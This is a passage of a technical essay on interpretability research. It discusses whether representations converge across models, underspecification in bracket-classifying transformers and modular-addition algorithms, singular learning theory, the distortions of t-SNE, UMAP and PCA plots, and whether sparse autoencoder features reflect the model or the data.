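Part of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that many similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even if the representations are unrelated. Wide layers produce more chance similarity, and deep networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both, they shuffled which image went with which caption, repeated the analysis many times, and counted only similarity that exceeded the shuffled results. This removed most of the convergence in scores that compare whole arrangements. Agreement on which items are nearest neighbours remained, but agreement on the distances to them did not. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites this work to suggest that the original result may partly reflect spurious correlations.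 That is fair for the convergence that disappeared, but chance can't account for the remaining agreement on neighbours.

The surviving agreement may be coarse. With only 1,024 items to choose from, a picture's nearest neighbours can be items that aren't very similar to it, simply because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they instead set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. Images and text therefore lead to similar broad categories but different arrangements within them.

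The newest test, in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), separates the scale of a pattern from whether its distances have to match. Earlier comparisons had mixed the two. Its large-scale measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items. Larger models agreed more on which items are neighbours and on which items the tree links, but the trend flattened when the links also had to have matching lengths. So the convergence extends beyond close neighbours, but it concerns which items belong together more than how far apart they are.

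Comparisons within one medium are more relevant to this question than comparisons between images and text, and they show much stronger agreement. In the enlarged collections, Koepke and colleagues found scores between 0.35 and 0.62 for pairs of models of the same kind. They also gave six language models long descriptions of photographs and compared how the models ordered the distances between descriptions of similar objects. The correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98, even across model families. The models were trained on overlapping but not identical text from the internet, so the result is good evidence that similar data lead to similar geometry. However, all of these tests use ordinary photographs and descriptions.

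### Brackets that fit two rules

Underspecification means that several solutions fit the same data equally well. It is always present in a trivial sense, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. It matters more when the solutions differ on new inputs, and large networks have ample capacity for that. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, cites a proof that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions.

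The bracket task that Wang and Murfet used comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. Half of the 200,000 training strings were properly nested, so they had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other half had unequal numbers, so they could not be properly nested. Li and colleagues left out every string that had equal numbers but with the brackets in the wrong order, and used 1,000 of these as a test.

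| String | In the training data? | Equal-Count | Nested | First-Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | accept | accept | accept |
| `((()` | yes | reject | reject | accept |
| `))((` | no | accept | reject | reject |
| `())(` | no | accept | reject | accept |

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kinds. On the excluded strings, 66 (24%) followed Equal-Count without exception. Another 28 (10%) followed Nested at least 90% of the time, though only three did so perfectly. Li and colleagues had not expected the 18 networks that followed First-Symbol, which accepts any string that starts with an opening bracket. This rule fails on half of the unbalanced training strings, so these networks must have used something else on familiar inputs. Li and colleagues suspect the rule is left over from early training, when it was useful, and that the networks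 later learned to suppress it, but only on the kinds of strings in the training data.

Li and colleagues describe rule-following as falling into distinct categories, and a plot of the networks' answers does show clusters. But more than half of the networks were between the three rules, so many had probably learned something messier than any of them.

These networks are tiny and their task is artificial, whereas Betker was talking about models with enough weights and training. More training does matter here, since the networks that settled on Nested often did so long after they had mastered the training data. But the same kind of split occurs elsewhere. Li and colleagues also studied 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. The training sentences fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary. The rules differ for "The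 boy who can swim will win", which the first rule turns into "Can the boy who swim will win?" Some networks followed the first rule and some the second. In an example Levine gives, a game-playing agent trained on levels that always had a coin at the right-hand end kept running right when researchers moved the coin.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Two networks can also give the same answer to every possible input but compute it differently. The standard example is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 8 = 4. Small transformers learn this task by placing the numbers on circles, much as language models do with months.

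The first method researchers found in such a network is now called the Clock. The network represents a and b by the cosines and sines of two angles, ka and kb, where k is the increase in angle from one number to the next. It multiplies these to get the cosine and sine of k(a + b), and gives each possible answer c the score cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer.

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described a second method, the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle and doesn't need to combine the angles in this way. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 0 and 4 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 3. The midpoint of 8 and 8 is 8, directly opposite 2. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, so the network can get the sum from the line. The lines for the different sums cut the circle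 into slices, hence the name. The method fails for 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. Zhong and colleagues used a prime number of hours, so no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite numbers still give a weak signal. The network makes up for this by using several circles with different values of k.

Networks trained on the same data learned different methods. Those with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and those whose attention always weighted both numbers equally tended to learn the Pizza. Some networks used both methods side by side.

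Two replies from 2025 dispute that these are different algorithms. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that both are versions of one abstract procedure, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem, in which each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates and combining several circles leaves only one. Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then studied all the neurons for one circle as a group instead of individually. They found that the two kinds of attention led to representations with equivalent shapes across hundreds of trained networks.

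How much this settles depends on how detailed a description must be to count as an algorithm. The replies make a good case that the general plan is the same, and that Zhong and colleagues gave too much weight to differences between individual neurons. But part of the procedure still varies. Levine notes that for group multiplication, the family of tasks that includes modular addition, the components a network uses change from one random seed to the next. In modular addition, these components are the values of k. When the number of hours is prime, nothing in the full addition table distinguishes one value of k from another, because multiplying every number by the same amount turns one circle into another and leaves all the sums correct. So the choice must come from the random starting weights or from which sums were in the training set.

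The same reply would not work for the brackets. Equal-Count and Nested give different answers to `))((`, so they cannot be the same algorithm under any description that preserves their answers.

### What chooses between solutions

In the bracket task, architecture had a large effect. Li and colleagues used the same data to train LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time. None of them learned Equal-Count, and all were closer to Nested. No one-layer transformer learned Nested, and two-layer transformers leaned towards it more than three-layer ones. The number of attention heads per layer made no detectable difference.

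Li and colleagues also separately varied two sources of chance, the random starting weights and the order of the training strings, and both mattered about equally. In the most extreme cases, changing just one of them changed the answers to more than 90% of the excluded strings. Even "the dataset" is therefore ambiguous, because the same collection in a different order can produce a different rule.

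Regularisation is any pressure during training towards simpler solutions. A common form, weight decay, shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Every one-layer transformer trained with weight decay learned Equal-Count, while 18 out of 30 trained without it learned First-Symbol. Weight decay pushed the two-layer networks towards Nested, even though counting seems simpler than checking the nesting. Which rule is simpler for a network therefore seems to depend on the network.

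This complicates one argument for convergence. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks favour simple solutions, and that larger networks favour them more strongly, which would leave fewer solutions to converge on. But if what counts as simple depends on the architecture, two networks with different architectures can both favour simple solutions and still end up with different ones.

### Simplicity against accuracy

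The local learning coefficient λ, singular learning theory's measure of complexity, depends on both the network and the data. To define it, start from a solution and consider all the nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^λ.

For one weight w with loss w², the region is the interval from −√ε to √ε, so λ = ½. For two weights with loss a² + b², it is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. But if the loss is a²b², either weight can vary freely while the other is zero. Levine shows that the region's area is then proportional to √ε, apart from a logarithmic factor, so λ is ½ again and the two weights are only as complex as one. In an ordinary statistical model, each parameter adds ½ to λ, so a solution with λ = 20 is about as complex as an ordinary model with 40 parameters, however many weights the network has.

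The log-odds formula that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use is the difference between the free energies of two solutions. After n examples, the free energy of each is approximately

F ≈ n × loss + λ log n,

where the logarithm is natural. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every setting of the weights, and the probability of the region around a solution is proportional to e^(−F), so the solution with the lower free energy wins. Suppose that a simple solution has λ = 20, an accurate one has λ = 50, and the simple one's loss is higher by 0.01 per example. The simple solution then pays 0.01n for its errors, and the accurate one pays 30 log n for its complexity.

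| Examples | Cost of the simple solution's errors | Cost of the accurate solution's complexity | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 276 | simple |
| 31,000 | 310 | 310 | neither |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 345 | accurate |

The change at roughly 31,000 examples is abrupt. With 1,000 more, the odds are about 8,000 to 1 in favour of the accurate solution. Two developers who draw data from the same source could therefore get different solutions if they stop on opposite sides of the threshold.

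All of this assumes that ordinary training behaves like Bayesian inference. Training follows a single path from one random starting point, whereas a Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence a hypothesis rather than a theorem, and Levine lists it as an open problem even for simple linear networks. An experiment by Wang and Murfet gives it some support. They used the theory to choose which bracket strings to add to the training data, and this changed the proportions of networks that learned each rule.

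But the bracket results also suggest a limit to the theory, which may well explain which solution is more common without explaining why a particular network has the other one. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so only λ can separate them, and the odds are roughly n raised to the difference in λ. With 200,000 strings, a difference of 1 would give odds of 200,000 to 1. Unless the two coefficients were almost equal, a Bayesian learner would almost always choose the same rule. Yet when Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on the original data with different seeds and orderings, most learned Equal-Count but some learned Nested.

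### What the data fix

Betker's claim is most accurate for behaviour on inputs similar to the training data. Training directly penalises departures from the data on such inputs, so networks with enough capacity and training can differ only slightly there.

The data determine less of the representational geometry. Models of the same kind arrange ordinary inputs very similarly, but models that give similar outputs on familiar inputs can still differ internally. In the two- and three-layer bracket networks, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that mark the places where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, using only familiar strings, on which all the networks gave nearly the same answers. Only some networks had such a head, and 96% of those went on to reject most of the excluded strings, as Nested requires. The head did not always cause this behavior, since disabling one common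 type made the networks follow Nested more closely.

The training data may determine the general plan of the algorithm a network learns, while the details depend on the architecture and chance. This seems to be the case for modular addition, but the bracket data did not determine even the general plan.

The training data determine a network's behaviour least on new inputs, because training does not penalise networks for disagreeing there. Developers can resolve a particular disagreement by adding examples. A dataset that included `))((` and similar strings, with the right labels, would rule out Equal-Count. But developers have to know about the disagreement first, and accuracy on familiar strings did not reveal it.

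## Plotting representations together with the data

Accuracy can hide such differences between networks, so people often look at the activations as well. To view thousands of activations at once, they usually draw a scatter plot with one dot for each input. A pattern in the plot can come from the network, the inputs, or the method used to reduce the activations to two dimensions.

### Making the plot

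One of the networks in *Visualizing Representations* reads handwritten digits and has a hundred units in its middle layer. The steps for plotting that layer are the same for any network:

1. Run a collection of images through the network.
2. Record the hundred numbers that the layer computes for each image.
3. Use a projection method to turn each list of a hundred numbers into a position on the page.
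4. Attach the original images to the dots, for example by colouring each dot by its digit or displaying the image when the reader points at it.

The last step is easy to leave out, but the plot is nearly useless without it. Olah demonstrates this with a plot of word embeddings. He tells readers to look at the cluster of male names on the left, then points out that they can't, because the dots have no words attached. From the dots alone, readers can conclude only that the data are probably not random. Claim (b) therefore holds for this kind of plot, since nobody can read the representation without the data.

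### What the projection keeps

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in activation space along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and plots the points along those two. Distances can shrink but never grow, so two dots that are far apart on the page are also far apart in activation space, but two dots that overlap may not be close. This matters less when the two directions capture more of the variation. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) plotted 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each of which a language model had turned into a list of 768 numbers. The two directions captured 6.6% of the variation, and the PCA plot was a blur.

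t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, preserves neighbours at the expense of most other distances. For each pair of inputs i and j it computes a number P_ij, which is large if the two activations are close compared with the others around them. A setting called the perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count. A matching number Q_ij, proportional to 1/(1 + distance²), measures how close the two dots are on the page. Each set of numbers adds up to one. The program then moves the dots around to minimise

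Σ P_ij log(P_ij / Q_ij),

where the sum runs over all pairs. Neighbours that end up far apart on the page have a large P and a small Q, so they add a lot to the total. Pairs that were never neighbours have a P close to zero and add almost nothing wherever they land, so the distance between two separate clusters on the page means very little. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, replaced P with a cruder rule that only records whether one point is among another's 15 nearest neighbours. The plot of handwritten digits hardly changed.

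UMAP, from 2018, belongs to the same family. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked dots together and pushes the rest apart. The pull is stronger than in t-SNE, so the clusters are tighter. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, both methods gave clear clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics, and t-SNE also gave each country its own small cluster. Across the four datasets that de Bodt and colleagues tested, t-SNE kept the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA was among the best at keeping the overall pattern of distances.

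### What Olah's plots are evidence about

The map of Wikipedia began with a network that learned a list of numbers for every English article by predicting which words the article contains. Olah plotted a random sample of the articles with t-SNE and found large regions for sport, music, films, species and science. The sport region was surprisingly large because athletes, teams, stadiums, seasons and tournaments all tend to have their own articles. That is a fact about Wikipedia, which anyone could confirm without a network by counting the articles in each category. The network contributed a measure of similarity based on words. A network that learned from the links between articles might have produced different borders between the regions, but the number of sport articles would have been the same.

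The plot of a translation model's activations is evidence about the model. Ilya Sutskever and colleagues built the model in 2014 from two recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. The first network reads an English sentence and ends with a single activation, from which the second produces the French. In the plot, the sentences formed groups according to their first word, with some smaller groups inside them for the second word, although one might expect sentences with similar meanings to have similar activations. The sentences could also have been grouped by subject, length or grammatical structure, so nothing in the data required them to be grouped mainly by first word.

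Olah suggests two reasons for the pattern. The activation is recorded just before the network produces the first French word, so it may emphasise the information used to produce that word. Alternatively, the first word may be harder to translate than later ones, which the network can partly predict from the words it has already produced. If the first explanation is right, the pattern is specific to that moment, and activations recorded a few words later should give different groups. Either way, the finding concerns which sentences are neighbours, which is what t-SNE preserves best.

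The third kind of pattern comes from the architecture. A sigmoid unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, and in a trained network most outputs are near 0 or 1. Five such units therefore place most digits near the corners of a five-dimensional cube, and a PCA plot shows the cube's flattened outline. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so many of the same digits have zeros in several coordinates, and their plot looks like spouts coming out of one point. Which digits share a corner still depends on the images and on training.

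### Comparing networks through distances

Retraining a network produces a new representation of the same data, which can look different for trivial reasons. Two units may have swapped places, or the whole representation may have rotated. Olah removes these differences by comparing the distances between data points instead of their positions.

Suppose a layer with two units places three images at A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0) and C = (0, 4). The distances are:

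| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 0 |

In a second network, the arrangement is rotated by a quarter turn, so the images are at (0, 0), (0, 3) and (−4, 0). Both coordinates of B and C have changed, but the table of distances is the same. A third network has A and B in the same places as in the first, but puts C at (3, 1). C is then 3.2 from A and only 1 from B, so this network represents B and C as similar, which the other two do not.

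The three distances from each network form a list, which is (3, 4, 5) for the first two networks and (3, 3.2, 1) for the third. If each list is treated as a point in space, the first two networks coincide and the third is 4.1 away. With thousands of images the lists are very long, but t-SNE can still project them. Hinton called this meta-SNE. Each dot in the plot is a whole representation, and two dots are close if the representations agree about which images are similar. Olah imagined watching a network move through such a plot during training and seeing early that it was heading towards a region of previous failures.

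The method requires all the networks to receive the same images, so it measures their agreement on a particular dataset. Two networks could agree on ordinary digits and differ on strange ones. The distances also depend on scale: doubling all of a network's activations changes its table, even though the relative distances between images stay the same. The nearest-neighbour scores that Huh and colleagues used to compare vision and language models avoid that problem, because doubling every distance leaves the neighbours unchanged.

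### Plotting averages and features

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, plotted averaged activations, whereas each dot in the earlier plots of single representations is an input. They ran a million training images through InceptionV1, an image classifier, and recorded the activation at one random patch of each image. They projected these activations with UMAP, laid a grid over the result and averaged the activations in each cell. For each average, they generated a picture by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's activation pointed in the same direction as the average. The atlas is a grid of these pictures, in which fur merges into paws, paws into bare ground, and ground into beaches and water.

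People can easily mistake everything in an atlas for a fact about the network, because the pictures come from the network. The people in the atlas had uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspected came from the photographs in the training set. They also warned that an atlas contains only activations that the sampled images produce, and that a path across the page, such as the one from water to cliffs, may not be a smooth path in activation space.

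Their best evidence about the network came from altering images to test a hypothesis drawn from the atlas. The atlas suggested that one detector responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and gums. When they pasted a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale, the network classified the picture as a great white shark. They tried ten patches of this kind on a thousand images each, and the network's classification changed to the intended class for about two in five images.

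In a map of SAE features, each dot is a direction in the SAE's dictionary, not the activation of a particular input, and two dots are close if their directions are similar. The data affect the map indirectly, through the corpus used to train the SAE and through the labels, which usually come from the inputs that activate each feature most. Such maps have appeared since 2023, when the feature browser Neuronpedia also started, and Anthropic's interpretability reports include interactive ones.

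By 2025 the number of features had become a problem. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a tool for examining only the features that match a chosen list of concepts, out of about 65,000 for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. Next to the UMAP plot, the tool displays a graph made without flattening the original space. The tool covers the features with small overlapping balls in that space, draws each ball as a node and links two nodes if their balls share a feature. One node held two features for music albums, which were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, although UMAP had distorted that closeness. Another held features for sugar, honey and bee, on the border between food and animals.

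The tool's maps also show how hard it is to read a trend from a series of plots. In the UMAP plots, features separate into two large clusters in the middle layers and merge again later. Yan and colleagues take this to mean that the model forms general concepts, specialises them and then integrates them, but their own graph shows several smaller clusters in the middle layers. The change could also come from the SAE or the projection, since each layer has its own. The tool also selects features imperfectly. It converts each concept and each feature's automatically written label into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and keeps the features whose labels are similar enough to the concept. A search for "fox", for example, returned features for Fox News.

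Recent tools for plotting inputs mostly focus on handling large datasets. DeepScatter, for example, runs in a web browser and loads more data as the user zooms in. This makes it practical to inspect individual items among millions, but it does not reduce distortion.

### How badly a plot can mislead

Some distortion is unavoidable in a two-dimensional plot. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations*, proved that keeping neighbours close and all other points far away typically requires a number of dimensions that grows with the logarithm of the number of points. The result concerns typical networks of neighbours, and real activations may be more orderly, but no projection method can remove the limit.

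t-SNE has a more specific weakness, which the same researchers describe in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025). Before normalisation, the closeness of two activations at distance d is e^(−d²/2σ²), where σ depends on how crowded the surroundings are. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies all these values by e^(−C/2σ²), and the factor disappears when t-SNE divides by their sum. Take two clusters with distances of 1 inside each cluster and 3 between them. Adding 100 to every squared distance turns these into 10.05 and 10.44. The points are now almost equally far from one another, but the t-SNE plot has exactly the same two clusters.

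The same property can be useful, because noise in many dimensions adds a similar amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE can find clusters despite the noise. The order of each point's neighbours also stays the same. So a t-SNE plot can be good evidence of which points belong together without measuring how strongly they do. UMAP plots had a similar weakness in a smaller set of experiments.

t-SNE can make a trained image classifier look more certain than it is. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) plotted a network's activations for small photographs of animals and vehicles. t-SNE put some ambiguous photographs inside well-separated clusters, even though the network spread its probability for them over several classes. A low perplexity also broke uniform groups into small fragments that did not exist in the activations.

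The sources disagree about outliers. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists finding outliers among the tasks that suit both methods, based on an earlier study in which people did this best with t-SNE and UMAP plots. Bergam and colleagues proved that in a large t-SNE plot, the gap between one point and the rest can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however extreme the original point was. In a sample of financial records with 50 frauds among 5,050 cases, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the other cases. People may well be good at spotting the outliers that t-SNE leaves visible, but it can hide others, so a PCA plot is a useful second check when looking for inputs that a network represents in an unusual way.

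Many published analyses ignore these limits. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, often to judge the density of clusters or the distances between them. In 44% of the papers, the authors did not explain their choice of method. Three of the 12 researchers they interviewed used UMAP partly because they thought reviewers might criticize an alternative. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also found that researchers commonly interpret distances between clusters that the projection does not preserve. These reviews count unsuitable uses, but some of the papers' conclusions may still have been right.

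### Changing one thing at a time

To find out where a pattern comes from, one can change the network, the data or the projection while leaving the other two alone.

Retraining the same network from new random weights shows whether a pattern was an accident of one training run. A pattern that survives could still come from the data, the task or the architecture, and training a network with a different architecture helps to separate these. The cube depends on the architecture, since ReLU units produce spouts from the same digits.

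An untrained network is another check, because nothing in its plot can come from learning. Researchers use the same kind of baseline for SAEs. For the cube, the check would probably show that architecture is only part of the cause. Sigmoid units with small random weights give outputs near one half, so the digits would sit near the middle of the cube until training pushed them into the corners.

Van der Maaten and Hinton's 2008 plot of handwritten digits used only the pixels, without a network, and the digits still formed recognisable clusters. Clusters of digits in a plot of a middle layer are therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to tell digits apart. The important comparison is how much better the layer separates the digits than the pixels do, which is why Olah plots both.

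One could also change the data by running the translation model on sentences that have the same meaning but start with different words, and on unrelated sentences that start with the same word. If the groups still follow the first word, the pattern does not depend on the original choice of sentences. Carter and colleagues suggested changing the data to learn about the data instead of the network. If the network stays the same, an atlas made from an unfamiliar collection of images summarizes that collection.

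Plots made with t-SNE and UMAP can mislead because the position of each dot depends on all the other dots. This usually matters little. When Liu and colleagues deleted one photograph and ran t-SNE again, the positions of the remaining dots changed by about 4% overall. But Bergam and colleagues took a language model's activations for 2,225 BBC news articles, which form clusters by topic, and added 220 artificial points designed to be close to many articles at once. A standard measure of how well the plot separated the topics fell by half, even though the articles' activations had not changed. PCA lets one avoid this problem by choosing the two directions once and using them for both datasets.

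**Changing the projection.** For *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), Nylund, Correll and Padilla ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets, changing only the random seed. In some datasets the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. Others were very stable, but stability was poor evidence that a pattern was real. For points drawn from a single round cloud with no clusters, UMAP produced nearly the same dense and sparse patches every time, because it was fitting the same accidental irregularities. Adding 1% or 5% random noise to the points before each run and taking each dot's median position across runs reduced these patches without much loss of quality. So it's worth disturbing the activations slightly as well as changing the seed, the perplexity and the method.

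A pattern that remains after all this still needs to be checked in the full activation space, where no projection can distort it. For the translation model, the check would be to count how many of each sentence's ten nearest activations belong to sentences with the same first word, and compare that with the number expected by chance.

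## Whether features found in activations belong to the model or to the data

A pattern can exist in the full activation space without affecting what the network does. In January 2025, Bilal Chughtai, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that decomposing activations is likely to turn up such patterns. They distinguished features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations describe the statistics of a layer's activations well, for example in as few bits as possible. Features of the model are the ones the network uses in its later computations. The argument applies to any method that looks at one layer in isolation, including SAEs, PCA and the study of single neurons.

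### A curve and four coloured shapes

One of their examples concerns inputs that lie on a curve. In a simple version, a network takes two numbers, x and y, and outputs x + y. In all the data y equals x², as in (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The network doesn't use this relationship. It adds any pair it gets, so it returns 4 for (3, 1). But if its middle layer carries x and y forward, the activations also lie on a curve, and an SAE trained on them would use up its dictionary representing short stretches of that curve. Anyone who studied the dictionary would mistake a fact about the data for a fact about the network.

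We can't tell from the network's answers on the data whether it uses the curve. This is another case of underspecification, because a network that ignored y and computed x + x² would give different answers only off the curve, such as 12 for (3, 1).

Real text contains far more relationships than a finite network can use. Activations are transformed inputs, so they preserve many relationships the network doesn't use. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that explaining everything in the activations may be harder than explaining the network.

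Their example of coloured shapes concerns structure that the network does use, but that an SAE divides up differently. Suppose a layer represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and later layers read the colour and the shape separately. Let red, blue, square and circle each have a direction of length one, all at right angles, so that the activation for a red square is the sum of the red and square directions. Two dictionaries of four directions can both copy every activation perfectly:

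| Dictionary | Active entries for a red square | Penalty ‖z‖₁ |
|---|---|---|
| red, blue, square, circle | red 1, square 1 | 2 |
| red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | red square 1.41 | 1.41 |

The composite entry is 1.41 because the activation has length √2 and the dictionary direction has length one. Training minimises the penalty, so it leads to the four composites, and a larger λ strengthens this effect. The result also depends on the size of the dictionary. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 composites but only 20 separate features, so a small dictionary can favour the separate features and a larger one can bring the composites back.

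### Two replies

One reply to Chughtai and colleagues was that researchers can test a feature's effect on the output and discard features that have none. This is right in principle, but deleting a feature can be a misleading test. Deleting the SAE feature for the stretch of curve around (3, 9) would change the output a lot, because it would also delete x and y. A better test is to move the activation off the curve and check whether the output is still x + y.

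Some methods use information about the network's computations during training. For example, end-to-end SAEs learn features that preserve the network's output, and transcoders learn to imitate what a component does to its input. Chughtai and colleagues answered that anyone who needs the network's computations to find its features has conceded their point. They also doubted that current versions of these methods fully solve the problem.

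Another reply was that several levels of description can be useful. Someone with the four composites still knows that the network represents red things and squares, and can add up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" to get the effect of "red". This is a good defence of SAEs as a way to find out what a network can tell apart, but it works less well for predicting behaviour on new combinations. If the network reads colour separately, someone who knows this can guess how it will treat a red triangle, while the list of composites has no entry for one.

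### What SAEs find in networks that have learned nothing

The argument so far is theoretical, but Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested a related question on real networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. If an SAE's features reflect what a network has learned, they should look much worse when the network has learned nothing.

They used the Pythia models, a family of language models whose developers released copies from before, during and after training. The sizes ran from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions:

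- the trained model;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept;
- the original model before its first training step;
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

In the control, a word has a different embedding each time it occurs, so no information about the text is left for an SAE to recover. The three randomised models have learned little or nothing, but their input vector for a given word is still the same each time.

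An SAE has too many features for people to label by hand, so Heap and colleagues used automatic interpretation. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of passages are the ones that activate the feature. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE.

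For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The randomised models were also closer to the trained one than to the control in how well the SAEs reproduced their activations. Models with weights randomised at their trained scale resembled the trained model more than the untrained original did, perhaps because training changes the size of the weights.

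The random networks' features probably scored high because their descriptions were accurate. If "Tuesday" always enters as the same vector, a random layer turns it into some other vector, and an SAE can give that vector a direction. Given passages containing "Tuesday", the labeller correctly describes the feature as the word "Tuesday". If an input x is a sum Dz of a few directions, then multiplying it by random weights W gives (WD)z, a sum of equally few directions with the same coefficients. Heap and colleagues also found that a random two-layer network made word vectors easier to write as short sums, so random networks may add some sparse structure. They left open whether preserving the input's sparse structure or adding to it is the larger effect.

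They did find a difference in what the features respond to. For each feature they took its strongest examples and worked out p_t, the share of the total activation that fell on token t. The token entropy is

−Σ p_t log p_t,

which is zero for a feature that responds to a single token and about 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, so later features depended less on particular tokens. In the randomised models it generally stayed lower and did not rise in this way. Heap and colleagues take this as a rough sign of abstraction, though entropy alone can't establish it, since the noise control had high entropy throughout.

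Two earlier studies had found that trained networks score better than random ones. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported that automatic interpretation distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, which fits the larger gap Heap and colleagues saw in small models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because rare words often correspond to rare concepts, so a feature for a word looks like a feature for an idea. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

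They conclude that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs have found something in a trained network that is absent from random ones, though they say SAEs may find such things.

### Random directions and repeated runs

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the network trained and randomized parts of the SAE. One baseline fixed the dictionary directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. Another did the same with the encoder, which determines which inputs activate each feature. A milder version let the dictionary directions move but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

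The milder version nearly matched ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. It scored 0.87 versus 0.90 on automatic interpretation, 0.69 versus 0.72 on detecting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on editing facts, such as making the model say Paris is in Japan without changing which language it says people speak there.

These results are less damaging than they look, because the milder baseline still lets directions learn a lot. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to a random one. The harsher baselines did worse on most tests. With a completely random dictionary, the editing score fell to about 0.6, and in one type of SAE the share of the activations' variation that the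 copy reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58. But in one comparison, the random dictionary still matched the ordinary SAE at detecting concepts, with both scoring 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will track a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. So reproducing activations well is poor evidence that an SAE has found the true directions. They call this a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

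A better test may be whether a feature reappears when someone retrains the SAE, and often it doesn't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed of an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They suggest treating SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model really uses.

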